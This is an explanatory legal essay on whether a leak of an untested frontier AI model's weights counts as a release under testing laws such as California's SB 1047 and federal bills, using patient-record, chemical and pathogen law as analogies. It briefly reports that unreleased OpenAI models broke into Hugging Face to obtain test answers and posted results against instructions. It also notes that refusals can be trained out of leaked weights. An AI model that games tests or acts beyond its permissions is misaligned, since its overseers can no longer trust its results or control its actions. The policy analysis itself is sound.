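# When Untested AI Model Weights Leak: Is It an Unauthorized Release, and Who Is Liable?

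## What a weight leak is and why a testing rule can miss it

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as files containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. This is one reason most of the leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet.

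A weight leak happens when a model's weights reach people whom the developer did not authorize to have them. Laws in several places require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If the weights leak before those tests, the public has an untested model that the developer did not release, so whether the developer has broken the law depends on how the law describes a release. Separate rules determine who is liable if somebody uses the leaked copy to do harm.

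### What a copy gives its holder

A company that runs a model on its own machines can see what customers do with it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credits the discovery partly to the closed service, because Anthropic could spot the misuse, ban the accounts and report them. Logs, account bans, and filters on inputs and outputs are separate from the model's weights, so a leaked copy of the weights doesn't include them.

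A copied model keeps its refusals, because the developer trains them into the weights. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusals out, or find the part of the model that produces them and disable it, which practitioners call abliteration. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once people can take a model home its safeguards are "effectively meaningless". A copy of an unreleased model may have no refusals to remove. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that testers often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public version.

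The developer also cannot take back a leaked copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights the company published on purpose, says that attackers could retrain them to get past refusals and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. The same is true of stolen weights. The larger model takes up 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Once a few hundred people are sharing the files, deleting them from any one site does little to stop them spreading.

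Publishing a model's weights is not wrong in itself. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need capable models too. A company that publishes weights at least has the chance to check them before a release it can't undo, and a leak removes that chance.

### How weights get out

How the weights leaked matters legally because it affects how much the developer could have done to prevent the leak and whether the leak counts as the developer's own act.

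In outside theft, an intruder breaks into the developer's systems and copies the weights. There is little public evidence of such theft. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile parties to access their weights. Reuters saw the letters, and its report, Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, notes that few cases of weight theft are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead repeatedly reported distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs without access to the weights. The companies still treat theft as a risk. According to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market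 listing that it had put off the first stage of training a new model while it strengthened its protection against weight theft.

An insider is an employee or contractor who abuses the access they already have. Transformer raises a newer variant, in which the insider gets the company's own AI model to hand its weights to a foreign government.

Developers also give copies of their models, or access to them, to customers, researchers, cloud companies and outside testers, and any of these partners can lose control of what it holds. *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (SC Media, 2026) describes a report by METR, which tests frontier models, that outsiders had probed its public systems in May 2026 in an attempt to gain access to such models. A month earlier, a group of outsiders had managed to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was offering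 only to a few companies. They got in through a vendor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to TechYes (2026). The headline of *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes them as "reportedly guessing where it was located". Although the title uses the word "leaked", this was unauthorized use of a model that stayed on someone else's server. The server's owner can stop that kind of use, but a developer loses that ability when the weights themselves leak.

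A weight leak can happen by accident, without anyone stealing the files or leaking them on purpose. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system made uploaded files public and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). If the files had been model weights, the same mistake would have caused a weight leak.

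A model might also copy itself. In July 2026 OpenAI found that unreleased models had acted outside their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In one incident, they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. In another, a model posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, against instructions. By Transformer's account, the models moved test data and results, with no sign that any model copied out its own weights. Still, a model that can publish files on the internet could presumably publish its weights if it could read them.

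Finally, a developer could stage a leak by releasing its own model anonymously and blaming a thief. It would get the publicity of a release and might escape the duties that come with one. Any law that excuses leaks needs some way to detect staged ones.

### What a testing mandate requires, and when

A testing mandate is a legal duty to assess a model for dangerous capabilities before a stated point, usually its release. OpenAI's work on the gpt-oss models, which it did under its own policy, shows what such an assessment can include. The company measured the larger model against its thresholds for biological and chemical capability, hacking, and the ability to improve AI systems. To simulate an attacker, it then used its best training methods to make copies of the model more dangerous in biology and chemistry and in hacking. An internal advisory group concluded that even these copies fell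 short of the level the company labels "High".

OpenAI tested altered copies because it was about to publish the weights. A developer that plans to sell access to a closed service has less reason to test altered copies, and may test the model with the service's filters on. Those tests give little evidence of how a copy without the filters would behave, so even a developer that had finished its tests might never have tested the version that leaked.

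There are sensible reasons to tie the testing duty to release. A model changes until training ends, so results from an early version may not hold for the finished one. A developer also has to run a model to test it, so a rule against all use before testing would forbid the tests too.

A finished but untested model can therefore sit lawfully on a company's server for weeks or months. Such an interval is ordinary. Anthropic's leaked drafts of March 2026 included the line "We have finished training a new AI model" while the company was still trying the model out with selected customers. After the OpenAI incidents, Transformer argued that models already endanger outsiders during this period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight onto people who were never passengers.

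Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, plans to launch it in April, and must test it before launch. If the weights leak in February, the developer has not yet missed a deadline. Outsiders now have an untested model, which the rule was meant to prevent, but the developer's duty to test may never have come due.

Negligence law has no such start date. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a developer may have to pay damages if it was careless in "developing, storing, or releasing" a system that then injures people. Of these, storing is the one relevant to a leak. But an injured person can sue only after the harm, while a testing mandate is meant to prevent it.

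### The leaks on record

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop reported that a user asked Meta, on the company's own GitHub page, to add the link there. Meta invoked copyright law in a takedown request to GitHub, quoted by Vice, and called one copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Meta had done limited testing on the model. Its research paper gave scores for bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but none for help with weapons or hacking, and no law then required any. That June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had weighed the risks. No regulator is known to have penalized the company.

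The next well-known case concerned Mistral, a French developer. In late January 2024 a model called "Miqu" surfaced through 4chan. Early users found it about as good as Mistral's strongest open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it, The Decoder reported. Some suspected a staged leak, since Mistral often released models with little announcement. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", VentureBeat reported. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace where a file came from. Mensch's account is plausible, but his company was the one under suspicion, and outsiders had little means of checking what he said. He did not mention safety tests, and no authority appears to have acted.

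Later cases are smaller or doubtful. Shortly before Nvidia published its Nemotron 3 Nano model on 15 December 2025, an employee uploaded the wrong folder to Hugging Face and a reader noticed. Winkler's *Innovative and almost completely open-source* does not report whether the folder held the weights. If it did, the mistake made them public only slightly earlier than Nvidia had planned.

In 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face account, burner22, made a far more serious claim in *numbat*, which it described as a half-finished training copy of Anthropic's next large model. There is good reason to doubt it. The uploader gave no source and cited as evidence only that the files were consistent with one another, which a forger could arrange. By the uploader's own account, the codename had already appeared in an earlier leak of Anthropic's source code, so anyone could have borrowed it. The upload listed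 one of 772 weight files, with a promise that the rest would follow. It also came with its own program code, which is risky to run whether or not the weights are real. If such a claim were true, it would be a hard case for a testing mandate, because nobody can finish testing a model that is still in training.

The public record contains no confirmed leak of a frontier model that the law still required its developer to test, and no court or regulator seems to have had to decide how the law treats such a leak.

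### The three texts and an invented case

Not all of the legal texts relevant here are binding. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, but the bill is still instructive because it made securing weights and testing separate duties. New York's RAISE Act is law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, while its accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

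No real leak has tested these provisions, so this section uses an invented one. A developer with revenue of $1 billion a year has spent $200 million on computing to train a frontier model, which the two American texts broadly define as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer does business in California, New York and the European Union, and is too large for any of the three texts to exclude it on grounds of size. It has finished training the model but has not done the tests that the law requires before release. A contractor with access to its servers copies the weights without permission. They appear on a file-sharing network, where strangers begin to download them, but nobody has yet been hurt.

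## Two ways the law defines a release: by what someone does or by what happens

In the everyday sense of the word, the contractor in the invented case released the weights. Whether the developer released them too is a harder question. Older laws already cover the same question for other things that escape from the people who should be guarding them, such as patient records, toxic chemicals and dangerous germs. Some of these laws define a release as something a company does, so a company whose material is stolen has released nothing. Others define it as an event that happens when the material gets out, whoever caused it, so the company may have to answer for a release that it tried to prevent.

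### Patient records: a release as an act

The clearest American ruling on an act definition concerns a hospital, the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center. In 2012 a thief took a laptop from a researcher's home, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates Civil Money Penalty* (2021). The National Law Review reports that the laptop held unencrypted records on 29,021 people, and that staff lost two unencrypted USB drives with records on about 5,600 more. The hospital told the authorities. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the federal health privacy law HIPAA, ordered the hospital to pay $4.3 million. The department said the hospital had broken one rule by failing to encrypt the devices and another by disclosing patients' records.

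The hospital appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In January 2021 three judges unanimously threw out the penalty (Fifth Circuit, 2021). Much of their ruling concerned the meaning of "disclosure". Covington's *M.D. Anderson Wins Appeal Over $4.3 Million HIPAA Penalty* (2021) gives the definition, which covers the release, transfer, "provision of access" to, or divulging of information outside the organization that holds it. An administrative judge at HHS had taken this to include any loss of control over the records, such as the theft of a laptop.

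The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that "release," "transfer," "provide" and "divulge" all describe actions, and that a hospital takes none of these actions when a burglar steals a laptop. The court said it "defies reason" to call theft a disclosure by the victim, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Fifth Circuit Issues Landmark HIPAA Decision That Will Impact Future OCR Investigations* (2021). It also held that HHS had to prove that someone outside the hospital had received the records, and that HHS had not done so.

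That last point would not help the developer in the invented case, since strangers are already downloading its weights. Its defence would be that it did not act.

An act doesn't have to be deliberate, though. Mintz's *Fifth Circuit Vacates $4.3M HIPAA Penalty* (2021) notes that the court allowed for "knowing or unknowing" disclosures. An employee who uploads the wrong folder to a public site, as happened at Nvidia in December 2025, has acted without meaning to publish anything. A court that followed M.D. Anderson could find that the employer had released the files, but that a company from which the same files were stolen had not.

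The hospital also won on encryption. HIPAA's security rule called for a mechanism to encrypt patient records, and the hospital had several, including an IronKey device for mobile equipment and tools for emails and files. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates MD Anderson HIPAA Penalty* quotes the court's view that the rule does not require a hospital to promise "bulletproof protection". It made no difference to the court that a better mechanism was possible or that three devices were unencrypted.

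The hospital paid nothing, although it had left the devices unencrypted and lost the records of more than 30,000 people. The disclosure rule did not cover theft, and the security rule required only that a mechanism exist. An AI law could leave the same gap if it required testing only when a developer acts to release a model, and required only that the developer have some protection in place.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. The judges also found that HHS had not penalized other organizations for similar losses and had misread the legal caps on penalties, and they treated each of their four grounds as sufficient. They were interpreting one definition in one federal regulation, so a court in New York or California would be free to read an AI law differently. The case is still closely relevant because AI laws define release with similar verbs, such as "make available" and "provide access".

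### Toxic chemicals: a release as an event

Congress chose the other approach in 1980 in the Superfund statute, known as CERCLA, which makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land. EPA's *Definition of "release"* quotes the statute's list of ways a substance can enter the environment, which begins with "spilling, leaking, pumping, pouring" and also includes escaping, leaching and dumping. Pumping, pouring and dumping are things people do, but a barrel can leak or a chemical can leach into the soil while nobody is there, so a release under this definition doesn't require anyone to act.

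Under CERCLA, an event can be a release even if no one did anything wrong. The U.S. Code has a separate category for releases that a federal permit allows. Liability comes from another part of the statute, which makes the owner or operator of a site pay for the clean-up without proof of carelessness, a rule known as strict liability.

One of the statute's few defences applies when an outsider alone caused the release. The owner has to prove that, and also that it handled the substance with due care and took precautions against what outsiders might foreseeably do. The defence does not cover acts of the owner's employees or agents, or of a third party acting in connection with a contract with the owner.

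Under a similar rule for AI, if an unknown hacker stole a developer's weights, the developer could escape liability by proving that its security was good. The developer in the invented case would have more trouble because the thief was a contractor with access to its servers. It could argue that the theft broke the contract and so was not connected with it. A regulator would answer that the contract gave the thief access, and I expect the regulator would have the stronger argument if the contractor was hired to work on those servers.

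CERCLA caps strict liability. The U.S. Code limits the liability of a ship carrying hazardous substances as cargo to $300 per gross ton or $5 million, whichever is greater. These caps make it easier to impose liability on someone who may not have been careless.

CERCLA does not apply to software, but it shows how a legislature could write a "deemed release" rule, which treats a leak as if the developer had released the model. A definition that included "leaking" and "escaping" would cover the contractor's copy and a model that copied itself out. A regulator that suspected a staged leak would also need to show only that the weights got out, without having to prove, as it must under an act definition, that the developer was behind the leak.

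The comparison is weaker for remedies. A company can often dig up contaminated soil at a known cost, but nobody can collect every copy of a file from the internet, so a duty to pay for clean-up would have little to cover.

### Dangerous germs: theft, loss and release as separate events

The federal rules on "select agents and toxins", listed germs and poisons that could cause mass harm, also deal with events, but they do not count theft as a kind of release. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify law enforcement and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires this even if the laboratory later recovers the material or somebody identifies the culprit.

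"Release" has a narrower meaning here. Oklahoma State University's *Notification for Theft, Loss, Release, or Destruction* tells the university's researchers that it means the exposure of a worker or an escape beyond the primary barriers of the containment area. A release also requires a different report. Under the parallel rule for plant diseases in the Code of Federal Regulations, the laboratory must state how much got out, when, for how long and from which room, how many people it may have exposed, and what it has done in response. The laboratory must follow up with a completed form within seven calendar days.

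A law that defines a release by what happens does not always count theft as a release. Under the pathogen rules, a stolen vial is a theft, a missing vial is a loss, and a cracked vial on the laboratory floor may be a release. The laboratory must notify the authorities in each case, whether or not it was careless. An AI law written this way would require a developer to report a theft of weights at once, without anyone having to decide whether the developer had released the model. It would not change the developer's duty to test, because a duty to report a theft does not require anyone to have tested the stolen model.

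### How to tell the two definitions apart

The word "release" describes an act in HIPAA and an event in CERCLA, so a court has to look at the words around it to decide which meaning applies.

The most useful clue to which definition a law uses is the verb and who performs it. "Deploy", "sell" and "make available" require a person or company to act, whereas a model can "leak" or "escape" without anyone doing it. A definition that names the developer as the one acting is stronger evidence that a release means an act, because it excludes acts by a thief.

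Words about intention also help, but they don't settle every case. A rule against "knowingly" releasing a model would not cover an accident, while the word "inadvertent" shows that the drafters thought a release could happen by mistake. California's SB 1047 listed "inadvertent release" of weights among the incidents that developers would have had to report. But "inadvertent" describes the wrong folder at Nvidia better than the invented case, where the contractor meant to take the weights and the developer did nothing.

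If a law lists theft of weights as an incident to report but doesn't mention theft when it defines deployment, a court will probably conclude that the legislators knew how to name theft and chose not to count it as deployment. Judges often draw this inference, but it is not conclusive, because drafters also use overlapping words to be safe. CERCLA, for example, uses "leaking", "escaping" and "leaching".

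A court can also look at what the law requires after a violation. If a company can correct the violation by withdrawing the product, the drafters were probably thinking of a company that still controls it.

### Federal bills that would require testing

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. The bill closest to such a mandate is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced that September by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the two senators who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data or weights on request. Those that did not comply could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least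 $1 million a day.

The bill defines "deploy" as "an action taken by" a developer "to release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system outside its custody, so the definition depends on what the developer does. The contractor's theft is not an action taken by the developer unless a court attributed it to the company, which courts rarely do when an agent steals from the firm that hired them. An accidental upload is less clear. The employee's action might count as the company's, but "to release" suggests that release must be the purpose of the action.

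The contractor would not break the ban either, because although it applies to any "person", only a developer can "deploy". But the bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce as a developer, so the ban could cover a stranger who retrained the leaked model and published the result. That person might be anonymous or abroad, which would make them far harder to fine than the company that lost the weights.

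The developer in the invented case could still have broken the law for a reason unrelated to the leak. Every covered developer must take part in the program, even one that has only begun training. If the developer had ignored the program, it was already breaking the law when the contractor copied the weights. If it had joined and testing was under way, it was complying, and the leak would not change that.

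A court has a practical reason to keep to the act definition. If a leak counted as deployment, and the violation lasted as long as outsiders had the model, the fine might never stop growing, because the developer cannot get the copies back. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $365 million, more than a third of the invented developer's annual revenue.

The bill does not require anyone to protect weights or report their theft. It defines an "adverse AI incident" to include a risk that a foreign adversary will turn a system into a weapon, but uses the term to describe what the program should study. The bill would also let the Energy Department ask for a copy of the weights, which would create another place from which they could leak.

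U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a different kind of bill in July 2026. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a provider to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before the provider "introduces" it into commerce. The agency could not block the release, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out, and the provider would not have to fix what the agency found.

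"Introduces" again describes something the provider does. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by" the offender is available, and a developer does not control a stranger's copy. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to comply. The provider could comply by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access. A developer could not withdraw leaked weights, which suggests that the drafters did not have leaks in mind. This argument is limited, because a company that published its weights on purpose could not withdraw them either, and the bill surely covers that.

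Elsewhere, Warner's bill does define a term by what happens. It defines an AI safety incident as "an event that materially increases the risk" that a system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. A weight leak could well qualify, but the bill would only create a channel for reporting such incidents voluntarily. Because the bill covers models based on how dangerous their abilities are, without a fixed threshold of computing power, nobody may yet know whether it covers an untested model when that model leaks.

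The *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with support from both parties, defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The developer must publish a report on its risk assessments by the time it does so. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so sending it to an outside tester is not deployment, but giving it to an early-access customer, which is how Mistral's Miqu model leaked, probably is. In such a case the developer would have deployed the model before the leak, so the leak would not affect its duty to publish the report.

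The bill lists "exfiltration" of weights, meaning their removal without permission, separately as a critical safety incident. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Missing the 72-hour deadline could cost up to $1 million for each day of delay. The duty to report applies even if nobody has been hurt, so the developer in the invented case would have to report. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses nearly the same words, but Counsel Stack's copy of the text limits the incident to exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury". Under that wording, the developer would not have to report the same theft until it caused such harm.

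The FRONTIER Act also has a narrower security duty, which would require large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers the protection of unpublished weights. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The invented developer's $200 million training run does not reach $1 billion on its own, so the developer might have to report a theft without having had a federal duty to prevent it.

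None of these bills is close to passing. A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Hawley and Blumenthal bill after its referral to committee on the day they introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed Obernolte's bill still in committee in September. On 7 October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had released her own principles for a law.

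Senate leaders have been discussing a broader rule, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators were debating a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Such a duty might apply even without a release, since a developer can be careless with a model it has never released. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, which could include New York's RAISE Act.

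## California's SB 1047: a security duty before training and a testing duty before release

SB 1047 had separate rules for protecting a model's weights, testing the model and reporting a theft, so a developer whose weights leaked could have broken one rule and complied with the others. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, including the $200 million model in the invented case.

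### Security before training begins

Before training a covered model, a developer must have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe changes after training. The protections must suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defines these as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who attack in several ways, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. In practice, the term usually means hackers who work for a government.

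M.D. Anderson won its case partly because HIPAA required only that an encryption mechanism exist. A developer could not use that defence under SB 1047, because its protections would have to be reasonable for the danger involved. But a developer with good security could still lose its weights to a skilled attacker without breaking the rule.

The clause sets when the protections must begin but not how long they must last. In the invented case the contractor copied the weights after training, so the developer might argue that it met its duty by securing the servers at the start. I don't think this would work, because the protections must guard against changes made after training and another clause requires the developer to re-evaluate them every year.

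The developer has a better argument here because the contractor was allowed onto the servers. It could say there was no "unauthorized access". The Attorney General, who would enforce the law, could answer that permission to work on a server is not permission to copy the weights, and that copying them was misuse in any case. The clause does not mention theft, but the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes it as a duty to prevent "model theft and misuse".

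The developer must also write a safety and security protocol before training, publish a redacted copy, and make senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors follow it. If the protocol limited who could copy weights and nobody enforced the limit, the developer also broke this duty.

To judge whether a developer took reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the model's risks. The bill calls these factors "relevant but not conclusive". They apply where the bill requires "reasonable care". The security clause requires reasonable "protections" instead, but a court would probably consider the same factors there.

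The comparison with other developers could help a careless company whose rivals were equally careless. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, acknowledged in *Guide to SB 1047* the worry that the industry's standard practice might itself be reckless. The factor on investigating risks would count against a developer that had run no tests, although the developer could reply that the tests were not yet due.

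The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the 20 March draft, which let a developer avoid the security duty by making a "positive safety determination". A developer could make this determination even before training if it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities. Otherwise, it had to protect the model until it could rule them out. By June the duty applied to every covered model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The final text still lets a developer match its security to the model's risks, but a developer that has not tested its model has little basis for claiming that the risks are low.

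### Testing before use or release

Before training, the developer only has to describe how it will test the model. The description must explain how the tests will assess changes made after training, which the bill defines to include removing safeguards. The tests would therefore have to account for the kind of altered copy a thief could make.

The assessment duty comes later. Before the developer uses the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, or makes it "available for commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", it must assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

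The rule on use matters because a company may use a model internally for months before launch. If the developer's engineers had already used the untested model to write the company's software, the developer had broken the testing rule before the contractor copied anything. If they had only been evaluating it, the tests were not yet due, and the developer broke the rule only if the leak made the model "available".

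The March draft would have been harder on this hypothetical developer. It required a developer without a positive safety determination to test its model "upon completion of training", whether or not it planned to release the model. This developer has finished training, so it might already have been late, though it could have disputed how soon "upon" required testing.

Later versions tied the assessment to use or release. In August Wiener also dropped a requirement to specify the tests before training. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing can involve trial and revision, so a developer might not know at the start which tests it would need. That is a good reason not to fix the tests in advance, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to leave a finished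 model untested until it wants to use or release it.

### Whether a leak is "making available"

The case for counting a leak as a release rests mainly on the words "foreseeably public". They cover more than "public" alone, so the drafters must have meant to include some situations in which the developer doesn't intend the public to have the model. A developer that leaves valuable weights poorly protected can foresee that someone will take and share them. The Attorney General could therefore argue that the developer made the model available by storing it carelessly, just as someone who leaves a loaded gun on a park bench makes it available to strangers. This reading would serve the bill's purpose, since the public gets the untested model whether the developer releases it or someone leaks it.

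But the bill forbids a developer to "make" a model available, and it sets the developer's duties "before using" the model or "before making" it available. These are all actions by the developer. A developer knows when it will launch a model, so it can test the model first, but it doesn't know when someone will steal it.

"Foreseeably" more naturally describes use that will follow from something the developer does, such as sharing a model with a limited group when the files are likely to spread. For example, Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and the model leaked in 2023. If LLaMA had been large enough for SB 1047 to cover, Meta would arguably have had to test it before giving it to the researchers, whether or not it later leaked.

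The duty to assess the model has no exception for developers that took reasonable care. If theft counted as making a model available, a developer with excellent security would therefore break the testing rule when its untested model was stolen. That result is hard to reconcile with the August amendments, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The Attorney General could argue that theft counts only when storage was careless, but the security clause already covers careless storage.

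Another clause requires a developer to send the Attorney General a compliance statement, including the result of the assessment, within 30 days of first making a model available. A developer whose untested model had just leaked would have no result to report, which suggests the drafters were thinking of planned releases.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the bill's vocabulary. In June 2024, *What policy makers need to know about AI*, an article by the research company Answer.AI, criticized the bill for using "deploy" and "release" without defining them. It proposed defining "release" as making the weights and code available. This would separate publishing a model from running it as a service, but it would not settle whether a stolen copy counts as released, because "making available" is the phrase in dispute.

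I think the developer in the invented case has the stronger argument. A mistaken upload by an employee would be harder to defend, because it would obviously lead to public use.

### Reporting the theft within 72 hours

SB 1047's definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident" includes the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights. The bill requires a developer to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened.

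The bill lists theft separately as an incident, which strengthens the argument that theft is not "making available" a model but doesn't settle the question. The same list includes "malicious use" of weights, which could happen after a developer deliberately released a model, so an incident can follow from a release. An accidental upload might be both an "inadvertent release" that the developer must report and a failure to test before making the model available.

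An event counts as an incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The developer of an untested model could argue that it does not know whether the model is dangerous, so nobody can demonstrate that the theft increased any risk. If a court accepted this, developers that delayed testing would have less to report than those that tested promptly. The Attorney General could reply that the bill covers only very large models because they may be dangerous, and that anyone who has the weights can remove any safeguards. A sensible developer would report the theft, since that is easier than explaining its silence later.

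### Copies outside the developer's control

The contractor's copy is identical to the original, and the bill expressly covers it because a "covered model derivative" includes "an unmodified copy of a covered model". The developer therefore cannot argue that the stolen files are a different model.

Several duties, however, extend only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". The developer must protect those copies and be able to shut them down, but it has neither duty for copies that strangers get from a file-sharing network. The reporting rule has the same limit. The developer must report the original theft, because it affected the model on the developer's own servers. If a stranger later used a leaked copy in an attack, the developer probably would not have to report the attack, even though the Attorney General would want to know.

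A stranger who altered the leaked model would have no duties either, unless they retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, which would make them the developer of a new covered model. Removing a model's refusals costs far less. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) put it at under $2.50 for the open models of the time.

The bill seems to contain a drafting mistake about such cheap changes. It counts a retrained copy as a derivative if the retraining used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes a copy retrained for a few dollars. The sponsors' summary defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, so they evidently meant to include such copies, and a court would probably try to read the bill that way.

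A developer that loses control of a copy is still responsible for having lost it. Harm counts as critical harm only if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model caused or materially enabled it. Because the list includes storage, harm from a leak can count even if the developer never released or used the model. According to the sponsors' summary, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the model. An attacker who needed a stolen $200 million model could rarely have built one, so this test would usually not help the developer.

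The Attorney General would still have to prove that the developer broke one of its duties, because causing a critical harm is not itself a violation. In the hypothetical case, the obvious candidate is the security duty.

### The penalty

A court could impose a penalty only if a violation causes death, bodily harm, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or if it "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum for a first violation is 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation it is 30 percent. That cost is calculated from average cloud prices at the time of training, so a developer that trained cheaply on its own machines could face a penalty based on more than it spent.

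In the hypothetical case, the contractor has stolen the weights but nobody has been hurt. Whether the developer pays anything may depend on whether taking the weights counts as "theft of property."

The bill's wording favours the Attorney General. Weights are valuable, and their owner keeps them secret. The bill's definition of an incident uses "theft" and "misappropriation" for the taking of weights. The penalty clause refers to bodily harm to "another human", but does not say that the stolen property must belong to someone else.

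The clause's purpose suggests the opposite reading. Calvin explained that the August amendments limited penalties to violations that "actually cause harm or imminent risk or threat to public safety", so the drafters were probably thinking of thefts committed with a model, such as one that breaks into bank accounts. It would also be odd for a court to fine a company because somebody stole from it, although regulators do fine companies for losing customers' data. A court could read the clause either way.

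The Attorney General would probably also argue that the leak is an imminent threat to public safety. To prove this, the state could download and test the leaked model. The result would depend on how dangerous the model is, which nobody knew when the weights leaked.

If either argument succeeded, and the state proved that better security would have stopped the contractor, the developer would owe at most $20 million, or 2 percent of its annual revenue. A later violation could cost up to $60 million. The bill doesn't specify whether two failures behind a single leak, such as weak security and an unsupervised contractor, would count as a first violation and a later one. If they did, the total could reach $80 million.

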